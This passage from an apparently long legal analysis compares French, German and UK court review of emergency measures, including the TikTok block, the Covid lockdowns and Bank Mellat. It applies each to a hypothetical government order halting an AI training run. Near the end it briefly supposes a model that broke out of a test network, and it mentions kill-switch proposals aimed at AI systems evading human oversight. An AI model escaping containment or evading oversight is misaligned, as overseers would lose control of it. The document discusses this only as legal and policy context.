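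The court ordered the French state to pay €3,000 to each association and €3,000 to the three individuals together toward their legal costs, which Journal du Net wrongly called compensation. Vincent Brengarth, a lawyer for some of the claimants, called the result a "Pyrrhic victory" because the court had accepted that governments may suspend a social network. Patrice Spinosi, who represented the Ligue des droits de l'homme, feared that a populist government would misuse the ruling.

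A company could gain more from such a judgment, because French law generally treats an unlawful decision as a fault for which the state may owe damages. The company would have to show that the illegality caused its loss. If the government could lawfully have imposed the first part of the block, the company would struggle to recover its losses from that period.

In October 2026 another French government prepared to use the judgment. Looters had damaged more than a thousand shops during protests on 17 October. On 22 October the prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, asked France's four main telecoms operators by letter to be ready to cut off TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram for a few hours during a demonstration two days later. The news site Blast revealed the letter in *Le premier ministre a préparé la coupure des réseaux sociaux*.

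According to Clubic's *Le gouvernement voulait pouvoir couper les réseaux sociaux pendant la manifestation*, Lecornu's staff cited the 2025 judgment to the operators' lawyers, who argued that the plan did not meet its conditions. The operators could not confine the block to particular areas at short notice, so it would have covered the whole country. People could easily have got around it, which made it hard to justify as necessary. The lawyers also saw no evidence that the government had exhausted milder options. They wanted a signed, dated, reasoned and published decision, but the government planned to send each operator a simple instruction. The demonstration was calm, and the government did not order the block.

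It had meanwhile used some milder measures. According to IBTimes UK's *France Reportedly Prepared To Block TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat After Unrest*, officials sent the platforms more than 100 urgent reports before the demonstration, about half of which led to account suspensions. Clubic's *Fais attention à ce que tu publies* (2026) reports that TikTok suspended some live streams and restricted searches about the protests. The 2025 judgment gives a government good reason to try such steps before a complete block, and to keep a record of them in case they fail.

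The judgment does less to stop governments from using timing to avoid review. Brunessen Bertrand, a law professor at the University of Rennes, told AFP that governments sometimes issue orders at the last moment so that a judge has no time to rule. The October plan was to announce the block about half an hour before it started, and the block would have ended long before the 48 hours allowed for a référé-liberté ruling had passed. A 90-day halt gives a developer time to reach a judge, but a government could avoid timely review by issuing a series of very short orders instead.

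Parliament may make the doctrine less important. Journal du Net's *Le Sénat adopte le retrait sous 24 heures des contenus* (2026) reports that in late October the Senate approved a government amendment giving platforms 24 hours to remove content inciting violence or be blocked or delisted. The bill was still before the National Assembly in mid-November, according to Human Rights Watch's *France* (2026). A statute would make a block easier to defend. In July 2026 the Conseil d'État upheld an order, made under French legislation, requiring the American internet company Cloudflare to block 19 addresses carrying sanctioned Russian media. Univers Freebox's *Le Conseil d'État tranche* (2026) reports that the court rejected Cloudflare's freedom-of-enterprise argument partly because the company already had the technical means to comply.

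### Could an AI halt meet the same conditions?

A French prime minister who issued the model order without statutory authority would first have to show exceptional circumstances. When Attal acted, people were already fighting in the streets. An AI-driven attack that was cutting hospitals off from their computers would probably be comparable, since it would endanger access to essential services, but a forecast that a model might enable such an attack next year probably would not be. The cases in between are harder. If a saved version of the model had leaked and criminals were preparing to use it, the danger could be immediate before anyone had been hurt. But the government would have to explain how stopping further training would help against a copy that others already had.

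The government would also have to show that existing law was inadequate. The developer would argue that the Commission could deal with the problem under the AI Act. Social networks made a similar argument after the October 2026 plan. La Lettre's *Coupure des réseaux sociaux* (2026) reports that their lobbyists invoked the Digital Services Act in a letter to France's media regulator. The question did not arise in the TikTok case, because most EU law does not apply in New Caledonia. In mainland France, the government could reply that national security remains France's own responsibility, or that the Commission could not act in time. It could also argue that Article 93 of the AI Act is a weak basis for stopping a training run, so the Commission may lack the power to do so.

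The developer would then propose milder measures, such as disconnecting the training system from the internet, removing the data that teaches the dangerous skill, or letting officials supervise the run. Under the TikTok judgment, the government can stop the run if none of these is available immediately, but it has to keep looking for one that would work. In the TikTok case, the court was partly protecting users' access to a platform where they discuss politics. Halting an unreleased model mainly affects the developer's freedom to do business, so a judge might apply the conditions less strictly than to a ban on a chatbot that millions of people use.

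The model order has an end date, which the TikTok block lacked, but the government would still have to explain why it needs 90 days to find and introduce a safer way to continue. If officials could have supervision in place after 20 days, the remaining 70 would be difficult to justify, and they would account for €210 million of the developer's €270 million loss. A well-drafted order would therefore name the alternatives the government is examining, set an early date for reviewing them and end as soon as one was ready.

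## Lockdown closures in the German courts

Germany's closures during the Covid-19 pandemic were much broader than the French government's two-week block of one app. German governments closed whole industries, some for months, and businesses sued in large numbers. Some businesses got urgent rulings within days, while other cases were still running in 2026.

The German states ordered most of the closures through ordinances under the federal Infection Protection Act. In spring 2020 the Act authorised the states only in general terms to take "necessary protective measures". In most states a business can ask the higher administrative court to review an ordinance directly. If the court suspends the ordinance, everyone benefits, not just the business that sued.

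### An unequal rule that stayed in force

In April 2020 Bavaria let shops reopen if they had no more than 800 square metres of sales space. Bookshops and bicycle shops could reopen regardless of size. A company with department stores in Bavaria, Berlin and Hamburg asked the Bavarian higher administrative court in Munich to suspend the rule. About 980 of its 1,660 employees were not working, and its revenue had fallen below 5% of the planned level.

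In *Corona-Pandemie* (2020), its order of 27 April, VGH München found that the rule broke the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment. Infection control gave no reason to favour large bookshops, because customers linger there and handle the books, and readers could buy from small shops and online sellers instead. The court accepted the exemption for DIY stores and garden centres, however, because these are usually on the edge of town and customers drive there.

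The company won on the law but did not get the suspension. The judges thought that striking out only the bookshops' privilege would mean doing the government's job, so a suspension would have opened every shop in Bavaria. The rule was due to expire six days later. Given the emergency and what they considered a minor breach, they declared the rule unconstitutional but left it in force. The Federal Administrative Court, the highest court for such cases, does not normally allow this, but it had left open whether an emergency could justify an exception.

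The company could still open 800 square metres of each store, because the judges rejected the government's argument that a large store could not qualify by closing off part of its floor. A developer under the model order might gain less from a late victory, because a court that ruled on day 84 might grant it only a declaration.

The Munich judges' test is otherwise more favourable to applicants than the one in Luxembourg. The judges first consider whether the main case would succeed. If it probably would, they have a strong reason to suspend the measure, provided that waiting for the final judgment would do serious enough harm to the applicant or others. A developer with a very strong legal case would therefore have a real chance in Munich even if its loss was only financial.

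In the order, the judges also warned that the longer the restrictions lasted, the more doubtful it became that the Act's general wording could support them. In November 2020 the federal parliament added a list of permitted measures to the Act. It also required states to give reasons for their ordinances and, as a rule, to limit them to four weeks at a time.

### Hotel bans and the second lockdown

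Courts examined the evidence more closely after the first weeks. On 8 May 2020 Lower Saxony ordered people arriving from abroad into quarantine, and three days later its higher administrative court suspended the rule. The Act allowed quarantine only for people who were ill or whom the authorities had reason to suspect of infection. Oberverwaltungsgericht Lüneburg (2020) held that such a suspicion needs a concrete and solid basis in fact, and that having crossed a border was not enough.

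In October several states barred hotels from accommodating tourists from German districts with high infection rates, generally those with more than 50 new cases per 100,000 people in a week. The operator of a holiday park in Lower Saxony applied on 13 October for a suspension of that state's ban and obtained it two days later, according to Arbeitgeberverband Lüneburg's *Beherbergungsverbot in Niedersachsen vorläufig außer Vollzug gesetzt* (2020). Baden-Württemberg's court suspended its state's ban on the same day. The court considered the ban disproportionate, according to Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages' *Aktueller Stand zu Beherbergungsverboten* (2020), because the state had not shown that staying in a hotel carried a particularly high risk of infection.

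The owner of holiday flats in Naumburg, Saxony-Anhalt, waited eight days for the same result, according to Oberverwaltungsgericht Sachsen-Anhalt's *Beherbergungsverbot in Sachsen-Anhalt vorläufig außer Vollzug gesetzt* (2020). Under the model order, a wait of two to eight days would cost the developer €6 million to €24 million, far less than a wait as long as RT France's.

The bans were also inconsistent. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that some states with few infections ignored restrictions that their leaders had agreed with the federal government. A traveller could therefore be barred from hotels in one state as an infection risk but allowed to stay in a hotel in a neighbouring state.

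This run of victories ended within weeks. Infections rose steeply, and from 2 November the states closed restaurants, gyms and most hotels. On 17 November the higher administrative court of Saxony refused to suspend the closure of gyms (Sächsisches Oberverwaltungsgericht 2020). Health offices could no longer trace most infections, so governments argued that they had to reduce contacts everywhere and did not have to show that gyms in particular spread the virus. The earlier hotel bans had singled out one activity, so governments needed a reason for choosing it.

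### The double hypothesis

In April 2021 the federal parliament passed a statute known as the "federal emergency brake". It imposed contact limits, business closures and a night curfew in every district where infections stayed above a fixed threshold. Administrative courts cannot suspend an act of parliament, so opponents of the curfew went directly to the Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht). The court refused to suspend the curfew on 5 May, thirteen days after the date of the statute.

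When deciding such applications, the Court first checks whether the complaint is inadmissible or obviously unfounded. If not, it sets the legal merits aside and compares the harm people would suffer if it left the law in force and later found it unconstitutional with the harm the public would suffer from losing the law's protection if it suspended the law and later found it valid. German lawyers call this comparison the double hypothesis. The Court suspends the law only if the first harm would clearly be greater. This standard is strict, and even stricter when the applicant wants to suspend a statute, according to the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Ablehnung einstweilige Anordnung vom 29.06.2021* (2021).

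Leaving an unconstitutional curfew in force would have confined people to their homes at night without justification, and that lost time could not be restored. But the curfew covered hours when relatively few people go out, had exceptions, and would expire on 30 June. Suspending a constitutional curfew would have deprived the authorities of a tool against a dangerous wave of infections. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Applications for a preliminary injunction against night curfews imposed by federal law* (2021) stresses that refusing to suspend the curfew did not mean that it was constitutional.

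Leaving the merits aside can change the outcome. Suppose the model order would prevent an accident that has a 2% chance of happening and would cost €27 billion. Suspending a valid order would then cost the public €540 million on average, while leaving an invalid one in force would cost the developer €270 million. Under the double hypothesis, which compares only these two amounts, the developer loses. Now suppose the judges think the order is 80% likely to be unlawful. If they weighted each mistake by its probability, they would compare €216 million for the developer with €108 million for the public, and would suspend the order. With these amounts, weighting by probability favours the developer whenever the order is more than two-thirds likely to be unlawful.

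The second calculation is too favorable to the developer, because an order can be unlawful even when the danger is real. An authority may have used the wrong statute against a model that can attack hospitals. Judges would be unlikely to disregard that danger because of the legal error, which is a good argument for the Constitutional Court's more cautious method.

A developer who goes to an administrative court may still face the double hypothesis, because judges there also weigh consequences when the legal question is too difficult to answer quickly. The Munich court did this when department stores argued that the closure violated their freedom of occupation, and it decided that protecting life had to come first for a short period. The developer therefore needs a legal objection that a judge can assess in a few days, such as unequal treatment or the authority's lack of power to order the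 halt.

### Latitude that shrinks

On 19 November 2021 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the emergency brake's contact limits and curfews. Its decision, *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021), begins with the principle that such measures must meet the ordinary constitutional standards "in every respect", even in a pandemic. But when the Court applied those standards, it gave parliament a great deal of latitude.

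Scientists disagreed about how well curfews worked. Where knowledge is uncertain and parliament cannot easily improve it, the Court asks whether parliament used the information available and reached a tenable conclusion, rather than deciding which experts are right. Parliament had consulted experts and could reasonably think that a curfew would reduce evening gatherings in private homes, which the police could hardly control. The Court also considered that the law applied for only about ten weeks and only where infections were high.

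This latitude depends on the uncertainty, so it does not last indefinitely. A legislature that keeps a serious restriction in force has time to study its effects and must use what it learns. If the original assumptions prove wrong, a law that was constitutional at first can become unconstitutional from then on. The reasoning resembles that of the French TikTok judgment, which allowed a complete block only while the government looked for a milder measure.

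The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil-liberties organisation that supported some of the losing complainants, observes that the Court emphasised parliament's wide latitude at almost every point. It was somewhat reassured by the high hurdles the Court set for curfews, with comprehensive ones permissible only in a situation of the utmost danger. The criticism is fair, because a court that accepts any tenable conclusion will seldom find a violation during the first months of a crisis. But the Court was reviewing an act of parliament that applied to the whole country, and a single agency's order against one company would not deserve the same deference.

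As with the curfew, the Court upheld the emergency brake's closure of restaurants, ruling in March 2022 on a restaurant company's challenge that the interference with freedom of occupation was justified (Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Pandemiebedingte Schließung von Gaststätten durch "Bundesnotbremse"* (2022)). An AI developer from outside the EU, such as an American company, might not be able to rely on that freedom, because the German constitution extends such rights only to domestic companies and, since a 2011 ruling, to companies from other EU states. It would then have to sue through a European subsidiary or rely on other rights, such as those in the Convention.

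### The final rulings on the first lockdown

On 22 November 2022 the Federal Administrative Court gave its first final judgments on the measures of spring 2020, more than two and a half years after they had ended. It ruled for the government in one case and against it in the other. Landesanwaltschaft Bayern (2023), the office that represents Bavaria in court, reports that the judges upheld Saxony's contact limits and its closure of restaurants and sports facilities, and accepted the Act's general wording as a sufficient basis for them at that stage of the pandemic.

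Bavaria lost its case over a rule that people could leave home only for good reasons, such as work, shopping or exercise. The court in Munich had already found the permitted reasons too narrow (VGH München (2021)), and the federal judges agreed. According to the Bayerisches Gesundheitsministerium, Bavaria's health ministry, the rule did not allow people to go out just to spend time in the open air, alone or with members of their household. Yet a person sitting alone outdoors infects nobody. Saxony's rule had let people be in public alone, and this small difference probably mattered more than the overall severity of either lockdown. Verfassungsblog's *Einmal Top, einmal Flop* (2022) sums up the two rulings as allowing a great deal, but not everything, at the start of a pandemic.

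In June 2023 the same court found Saxony's April 2020 ban on political gatherings disproportionate. The authorities could grant exceptions, but the state had not specified when a gathering would be safe enough to permit. The ban's legal basis was valid, according to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *Untersagung von Versammlungen anlässlich der Corona-Pandemie* (2023), so the ban was unlawful only because these conditions were missing.

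The courts mostly upheld the restrictions of the second lockdown. In 2022 the Saxon court upheld the closures of hotels, restaurants, gyms and leisure sport, although the Federal Administrative Court later declared one provision of the ordinance that imposed them invalid. VGH München's *Rechtmäßgkeit der Untersagung von Gastronomiebetrieben und Beherbungsbetrieben in der Corona-Pandemie* (2024) upheld Bavaria's closures of restaurants and hotels, partly because restaurants could still sell takeaway food and the state had paid out aid. The Munich court also upheld a strict curfew from that winter, because further exceptions would have led to more contact between people.

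Some measures failed because of their wording. Bavaria had closed businesses that did not serve the necessities of daily life "but" leisure, and its examples included libraries and training centres. The Munich judges read this as two separate conditions, which several of the examples did not meet. The Federal Administrative Court had to accept that reading of state law, so it confirmed that the rule was too unclear to be valid (Landesanwaltschaft Bayern, 2024). In March 2026 the court in Münster rejected a rule for shops in North Rhine-Westphalia whose content depended on web pages that a scientific institute could change. Heuking (2026), the law firm that won the case for the bookseller Thalia, says the judges were especially strict because breaking the rule could lead to a fine.

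Later discoveries about the virus did little to help claimants. One argued that a positive PCR test did not prove that a person was infectious. The court in VGH München (2025) answered that the many daily tests still showed how far the virus had spread. It added that a danger the authorities had properly forecast still counts as a danger in law even if it later turns out not to have existed.

### Counting wins

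In *The Bound Executive* (2021), Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed the use of emergency powers during the pandemic in around a hundred countries. They concluded that courts, legislatures and regional governments had restrained national leaders more than the theory of an "unbound" executive would predict. The University of Trento's COVID-19 litigation database, supported by the World Health Organization, contains rulings from dozens of countries.

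These sources show that judicial review continued in many countries during a global emergency and that governments sometimes lost, but they are a poor basis for estimating a claimant's chances. Ginsburg and Versteeg compared countries, and one prominent ruling can show that a country's courts were active even if hundreds of other claims failed. A database of selected rulings does not show how many cases it leaves out, and researchers are more likely to notice a surprising victory than a routine refusal.

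Even a complete list of German cases would be hard to turn into a success rate. The department stores won a declaration and their legal costs, but the rule stayed in force, so one researcher might record a success and another a failure. After the Baden-Württemberg court suspended the hotel ban, no other hotel in the state had reason to sue, so relief for all of them counts as one victory. When a court refused to suspend a closure, other businesses could still sue, and each further refusal counts as another defeat. The success rate can therefore be low even if the rulings helped a great many people. A count also leaves out when relief came. Bavaria's stay-at-home rule counts as a government defeat, though it had expired long before any court ruled against it.

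### A halt aimed at one developer

The model order would not be an ordinance, because it addresses a single company. In Germany, an objection or lawsuit against an individual order normally suspends it automatically. The authority can prevent this by ordering immediate enforcement, and some statutes rule out automatic suspension. The developer would then ask an administrative court to restore the suspension. An authority that orders immediate enforcement must explain in writing why this particular order cannot wait, unless it is an emergency measure against imminent danger. If the authority only repeats that AI is dangerous, the developer can argue without expert evidence that the explanation is inadequate.

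The developer would probably argue next that the authority had acted inconsistently by halting its training run but not a competitor's. In the department-store case, the judges compared sales floors and customers, which anyone could see. The developer would have to compare the two training runs, and the details of its competitor's may be secret. Anthropic could test the weaker models it cited in June 2026 because they were already available, but a company cannot test a rival's unfinished model. The developer might ask the court to make the authority disclose its reasons for leaving the rival alone. Even if the developer won, the win might not last, because the authority could respond by halting both runs.

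The authority could not rely on the argument on which courts upheld the November closures. Gyms had to close because every contact added a little to a wave of infections, whoever caused it. Stopping one training run does not noticeably reduce a general risk that a dozen others create, so the authority has to show that this run is dangerous. The hotel cases are a closer comparison, and the states lost those because they could not show why they had chosen hotels.

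German judges would also look closely at the evidence of danger because, unlike the EU courts in *Pfizer*, they usually decide for themselves whether the facts justify an individual safety order. The authority would still benefit from the rule on forecasts, but only until it renewed the order. New evidence would probably arrive sooner than in a lockdown because officials can test the saved model during the pause, and they may learn more in three weeks than governments learned about the virus in months. If the authority did no testing, it could not expect the court to keep treating the danger as uncertain.

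The Bavarian stay-at-home ruling suggests that an order halting training should still allow work that adds no danger. The developer could copy the latest saved version of the model to a secure backup, or run it on an isolated machine to find the flaw that worried the authority. Banning this work too would resemble the ban on sitting alone outdoors, and it would delay the repair that could end the halt.

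The 90 days would be hard to defend. Bavaria's shop rule lasted two weeks, ordinances after November 2020 normally lasted four, and even the emergency brake, an act of parliament, ran for 69 days. The curfew also ended earlier in any district where infections fell far enough. If the authority relied on a general power to prevent danger, the Munich judges' doubts about long restrictions without a specific statute would also apply. The authority would do better to order a four-week halt and decide on any extension in light of the tests.

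## Security orders and lockdown rules in the UK courts

No British statute was written to let ministers halt an AI model, but Parliament debated such a power in 2026. In May Alex Sobel, a Labour and Co-operative MP, proposed adding a "kill switch" to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and their suppliers. Eleven MPs and the campaign group Control AI supported him, but the government did not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

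### The kill-switch proposals

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces Sobel's clause. Under the clause, regulations could let the Secretary of State direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had helped to compromise an important computer network, and that this could lead to a catastrophe such as large-scale disruption of essential services. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days. Data-centre operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular exercises.

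A minister could not have used this power for the model order, because the clause applied only to AI systems already available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in the UK, and only once a network was in trouble. Andrea Miotti, Control AI's founder, said the power would also help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in the UK. Under the clause's wording, the government could have stopped such a developer only indirectly. Data centres used for training would also have needed the shutdown equipment, and ministers could have closed the premises if an operator failed to install it.

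An operator that faced this kind of enforcement could have asked the High Court to confirm, change or cancel the minister's action, or to award compensation. That is more than a judge can normally do in judicial review. Under the clause, an operator that received an emergency shutdown direction could not have used this route and would have had to rely on ordinary judicial review. An operator that obeyed the rules could therefore have had a weaker remedy than one that broke them. The clause required only written notice and reasons as soon as practicable after ministers had acted, although Computer Weekly reported that operators would get as much notice as possible.

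The Commons passed the bill on 16 June without the clause. In early September, while a Lords committee was examining the bill, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers. He called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that he wanted ministers to use them only as a last resort.

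In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, the Cabinet Office promised to look at strengthening the bill against AI systems that evade human oversight. The government tabled its own clause as an amendment a week later and said that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

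Commentators disagree about how far this clause goes. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, writes that ministers would have very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and penalise those that refuse. She also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantial changes. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a narrower power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, and neither writer describes a power to stop a model.

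As far as public records show, the bill had not become law when it returned to the Commons on 24 November. MPs rejected a change to one of the Lords' amendments by 278 votes to 93 that day, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

A court would want to know how the government had weighed the rights of the companies affected. When ministers introduce a bill, they must state whether they consider it compatible with the Convention, and they often publish a memorandum explaining why. UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists impact assessments and memoranda on the powers delegated to ministers among the bill's papers up to early September 2026, but no separate human-rights memorandum that might have discussed property rights.

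### Powers a minister could use instead

Clause 43 of the bill might matter more to a developer. It lets ministers give directions to regulated organisations in the interests of national security, and the bill extends the cyber-security rules to data centres. A minister might therefore try to direct a data centre to stop hosting a training run. Most of the loss would fall on the developer. In the UK, the fact that the direction was given to the data centre would not usually prevent the developer from suing, because a claimant in judicial review needs only a "sufficient interest" in the decision. The EU courts' requirement of direct and individual concern is much stricter.

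The Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which ministers did not use during the pandemic, also lets them make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare or security. The emergency must have begun or be about to begin, and existing legislation must be inadequate or too slow. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days at most. The government would need at least three successive sets of regulations to keep the model order in force for 90 days, and would have to show each time that the emergency continued.

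Either power would apply only to a training run in the UK. Smith points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models, so the most likely target would be a foreign company renting computers in Britain. The company could move the run abroad unless the order also stopped it from taking the model out of the country.

### What a court can do under the Human Rights Act

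The Human Rights Act 1998 lets people and companies rely on Convention rights in British courts. A court's powers over a halt depend on the halt's legal form. The High Court can quash a minister's individual order if it breaches the developer's rights. It can also quash most secondary legislation, such as regulations, on the same ground, unless the Act that authorises the legislation makes the breach unavoidable. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act count as secondary legislation for this purpose, even if they amend an Act of Parliament.

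No British court can quash an Act of the Westminster Parliament for breaching the Convention. Judges must first try to interpret the Act compatibly with Convention rights. If they cannot, a higher court may declare it incompatible, but the Act stays in force until Parliament or ministers change it. The House of Lords, then the highest court, made such a declaration in December 2004 about the indefinite detention of foreign terrorism suspects, and Parliament replaced the detention power the following March. A similar delay would take up nearly all of the model order's 90 days.

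This gives a government a reason to put a controversial halt into an Act. Parliament can legislate quickly, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in less than a week. But MPs would then have to publicly debate a measure against one company, which ministers might want to avoid if the evidence was secret.

Even a developer that wins might not be able to restart its run immediately. Since 2022 courts have been able to delay the effect of a quashing order or limit that effect to the future. If the minister had good reasons for concern but used the wrong procedure, a judge might give the government two weeks to issue a proper order. The delay would cost the developer another €42 million.

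A court may also award damages for a breach of Convention rights if they are necessary to give the claimant adequate redress. English law gives no general right to compensation for an unlawful public decision, so the developer would have to prove either a breach of a Convention right, such as the right to property, or an established civil wrong, such as the deliberate abuse of public office.

### Why the order against Bank Mellat fell

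The leading British case on proportionality concerned an order that, like the model order, targeted one company. In October 2009 the Treasury prohibited everyone in the UK financial sector from doing business with Bank Mellat, a large Iranian bank. The Treasury said the bank had provided services to companies involved in Iran's nuclear programme. The Supreme Court quashed the order by five votes to four in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013).

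Lord Sumption, who wrote the main judgment, asked four questions that British courts still use. Is the objective important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right? Is the measure rationally connected to that objective? Could the government have used a less intrusive measure? Given all this and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests?

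The Treasury lost because it could not explain why it had singled out this bank, although nobody doubted that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was important enough to justify such an order. Companies working for the nuclear programme could use other Iranian banks, and any international bank risked serving them unknowingly. The majority considered the distinction arbitrary and the harm to the bank out of proportion to anything the order could achieve.

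Lord Reed dissented. He thought a measure could help without solving the whole problem, and he would have given the Treasury more latitude. His view has some force, because a government often has to start somewhere, and closing one route may at least cause delay. But if other routes are just as easy to use, the delay may be very short, and the company that bears the whole burden is entitled to know why the government singled it out.

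A halted developer would rely heavily on this case. If the developer could prove that weaker models could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed about Fable 5, a British judge might find that the order failed the test without deciding how dangerous AI is. The government would have to point to a real difference, such as a skill that only this model had shown or a security failure at this company.

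Bank Mellat also won because the Treasury had not consulted it before making the order. Parliament's approval did not replace a hearing, because the order named the bank, took effect at once and could do it serious damage. Warning the bank beforehand would have been practical. A developer would probably also be entitled to a hearing before an order was made against it, unless advance notice would let it defeat the order.

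Parliament has since made it harder to turn this kind of victory into a remedy. Under a 2015 rule, a court must normally refuse a remedy if the outcome for the claimant would very probably have been much the same without the mistake. A developer that complains that it got no hearing should therefore explain what it would have said, for example, that it could repair the fault in a week.

The bank had waited three years and eight months for the ruling. It then claimed damages, and the government settled in 2019 on undisclosed terms.

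### LetterOne and the sale of a broadband company

National-security orders have since fared better in court. In January 2021 the investment group LetterOne bought Upp, a company building a broadband network in eastern England. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the UK sanctioned two of LetterOne's founders, Mikhail Fridman and Petr Aven. In December 2022 the government ordered LetterOne to sell Upp under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers block or undo acquisitions that threaten national security. Virgin Media O2 bought Upp in 2023.

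LetterOne argued that a forced sale was unnecessary because the government could have kept the founders away from the network by other means. The High Court rejected its challenge in November 2024, almost two years after the order. Ministers could act before anyone misused the network, and the judge gave considerable weight to the government's view that the founders might still have influence over the group and that the proposed safeguards would not remove the risk.

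Supervised training would face the same objection. A minister could say that an inspector might miss something or that the developer might mislead the inspector, and a judge would be reluctant to disagree. The developer would have a better chance if it offered a safeguard that did not depend on trusting the developer, such as letting the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, control access to the computers.

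The model order is milder in that it is temporary. But LetterOne at least received the price Virgin Media O2 paid, while nobody would pay a halted developer for its lost time.

### Sanctions and Lord Leggatt's dissent

The Supreme Court discussed deference at greater length in July 2025, when it decided two sanctions cases together. The first concerned Eugene Shvidler, a British and American citizen and long-standing associate of the Russian businessman Roman Abramovich. He was a director of Evraz, a steel and mining company with large operations in Russia, until March 2022, when the Foreign Secretary froze his assets. The second concerned Dalston Projects, which owned a yacht, the *Phi*. The Transport Secretary detained the yacht in London a few days after the Shvidler freeze because its ultimate owner, Sergei Naumenko, was Russian, although he was not himself under sanctions.

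Shvidler and Dalston Projects both lost. Lord Sales and Lady Rose, who wrote the majority judgment, held that the courts must decide for themselves whether a measure is proportionate, rather than just ask whether the minister's view was reasonable. But ministers have a wide margin of judgment in foreign policy and national security, because they have better information and advice than a court and answer to Parliament.

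The majority also held that sanctions work through their combined effect, so the government did not have to show that freezing Shvidler's assets would by itself change the Russian government's conduct. It was enough that the freeze could add to the pressure and encourage people in a similar position to distance themselves from that government. The judges acknowledged the hardship but thought that sanctions often have to be severe and open-ended to work.

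Lord Leggatt dissented in Shvidler's case. He thought that the government's reasons did not withstand scrutiny and that the connection between Shvidler's assets and the war was too speculative. Shvidler, a British citizen, had done nothing illegal, and the freeze had taken away his freedom to use almost everything he owned. Because the court had to judge proportionality for itself, Lord Leggatt thought it could not accept a minister's belief in a measure as a substitute for evidence.

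His dissent would help a developer, though a lower court must follow the majority. The argument about combined effects is easy to abuse, because a government can claim that almost any individual measure adds a little to a general policy. The majority would reply that sanctions could never work if each person on the list could escape by pointing out how little he mattered. That reply is good when the government has sanctioned well over a thousand people, but it does not help a government that halts one training run.

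The government could try to get around *Bank Mellat* by halting every comparable run and citing the sanctions judgment, but the order would then be harder to justify at the last step. If ten developers each lost €270 million, the total would be €2.7 billion. Halting all ten runs to prevent a single €27 billion accident would be worthwhile only if the accident's probability exceeded 10%, compared with 1% for halting one run. If each run added its own equal risk, the threshold per run would stay at 1%, so the government would have to show that the other nine were dangerous too.

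### Evidence the developer cannot see

In a security case, the government may say that it cannot show the developer its evidence. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a court can allow a closed material procedure in a civil case only if the judge finds that open disclosure would damage national security and that a closed procedure is in the interests of the fair and effective administration of justice. The government then shows the sensitive evidence to the judge in a hearing that the developer and its lawyers cannot attend. Sanctions cases and some others have their own similar rules.

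A special advocate, a barrister with security clearance, represents the absent developer's interests. The advocate can meet the developer before seeing the secret evidence, but afterwards needs the court's permission to discuss the case with them. The advocate can also argue for more disclosure and challenge the government's witnesses.

In *AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords held that a person under a control order, which severely limited a terrorism suspect's freedom, had to be told enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The Court of Appeal applied this requirement in 2015 to later restrictions on Bank Mellat. The Supreme Court has not required the same disclosure in every type of case. In *Tariq v Home Office* (2011), it held that a Home Office employee who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance was not entitled to that disclosure.

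A developer should argue that the model order is closer to Bank Mellat's case than to Tariq's, because the order would severely restrict a business. If the argument succeeded, the government would have to disclose at least the outline of its allegations. An allegation that the model is dangerous would be too vague to answer, but if the developer were told that the model broke out of a test network twice in August, it could look for another explanation.

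In 2011 most special advocates told the government that closed procedures were inherently unfair, because they often could not answer secret allegations without asking the person concerned. This could be especially serious in AI cases. A special advocate might read that a model had attacked a hospital's computers in a secret test. A company engineer might see within minutes that the test was faulty, but the advocate would not be allowed to ask. The court could reduce the problem by giving the advocate an independent AI expert with security clearance.

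Sometimes the government has less reason for secrecy than it claims. In the Bank Mellat appeal, the Treasury persuaded the Supreme Court to look at a secret judgment in a closed session, the first in the Court's history. Lord Neuberger, the Court's president, said afterwards that nothing in the judgment could have affected the Court's reasoning. In an AI case, intelligence about a foreign state's plans to steal the model may have to stay secret, but a judge should ask why the developer cannot see the results of tests on its own model.

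### How far should judges defer?

Ministers can make a good case that courts should defer to them on AI. Judges cannot test AI models themselves and hear one case at a time, while the government can consult the AI Security Institute, the intelligence services and foreign allies. In *Lord Carlile* (2014), the Home Secretary had refused to let Maryam Rajavi, an exiled Iranian opposition leader, come to Westminster to meet members of Parliament, fearing that Iran would retaliate against British interests. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal by four votes to one because the government had much more experience in predicting how Iran would react. A forecast of how hostile hackers would use a model might deserve similar deference.

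Experience of foreign governments does not automatically give a minister expertise in AI, though. If the AI Security Institute had tested the halted model and recommended a pause, a judge would have good reason to listen to the minister. If the minister had acted against the institute's advice or without seeking it, the argument from expertise would favour the developer. A vague law would also weaken the minister's argument. Miller recounts that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked a minister for an example of what the new AI clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

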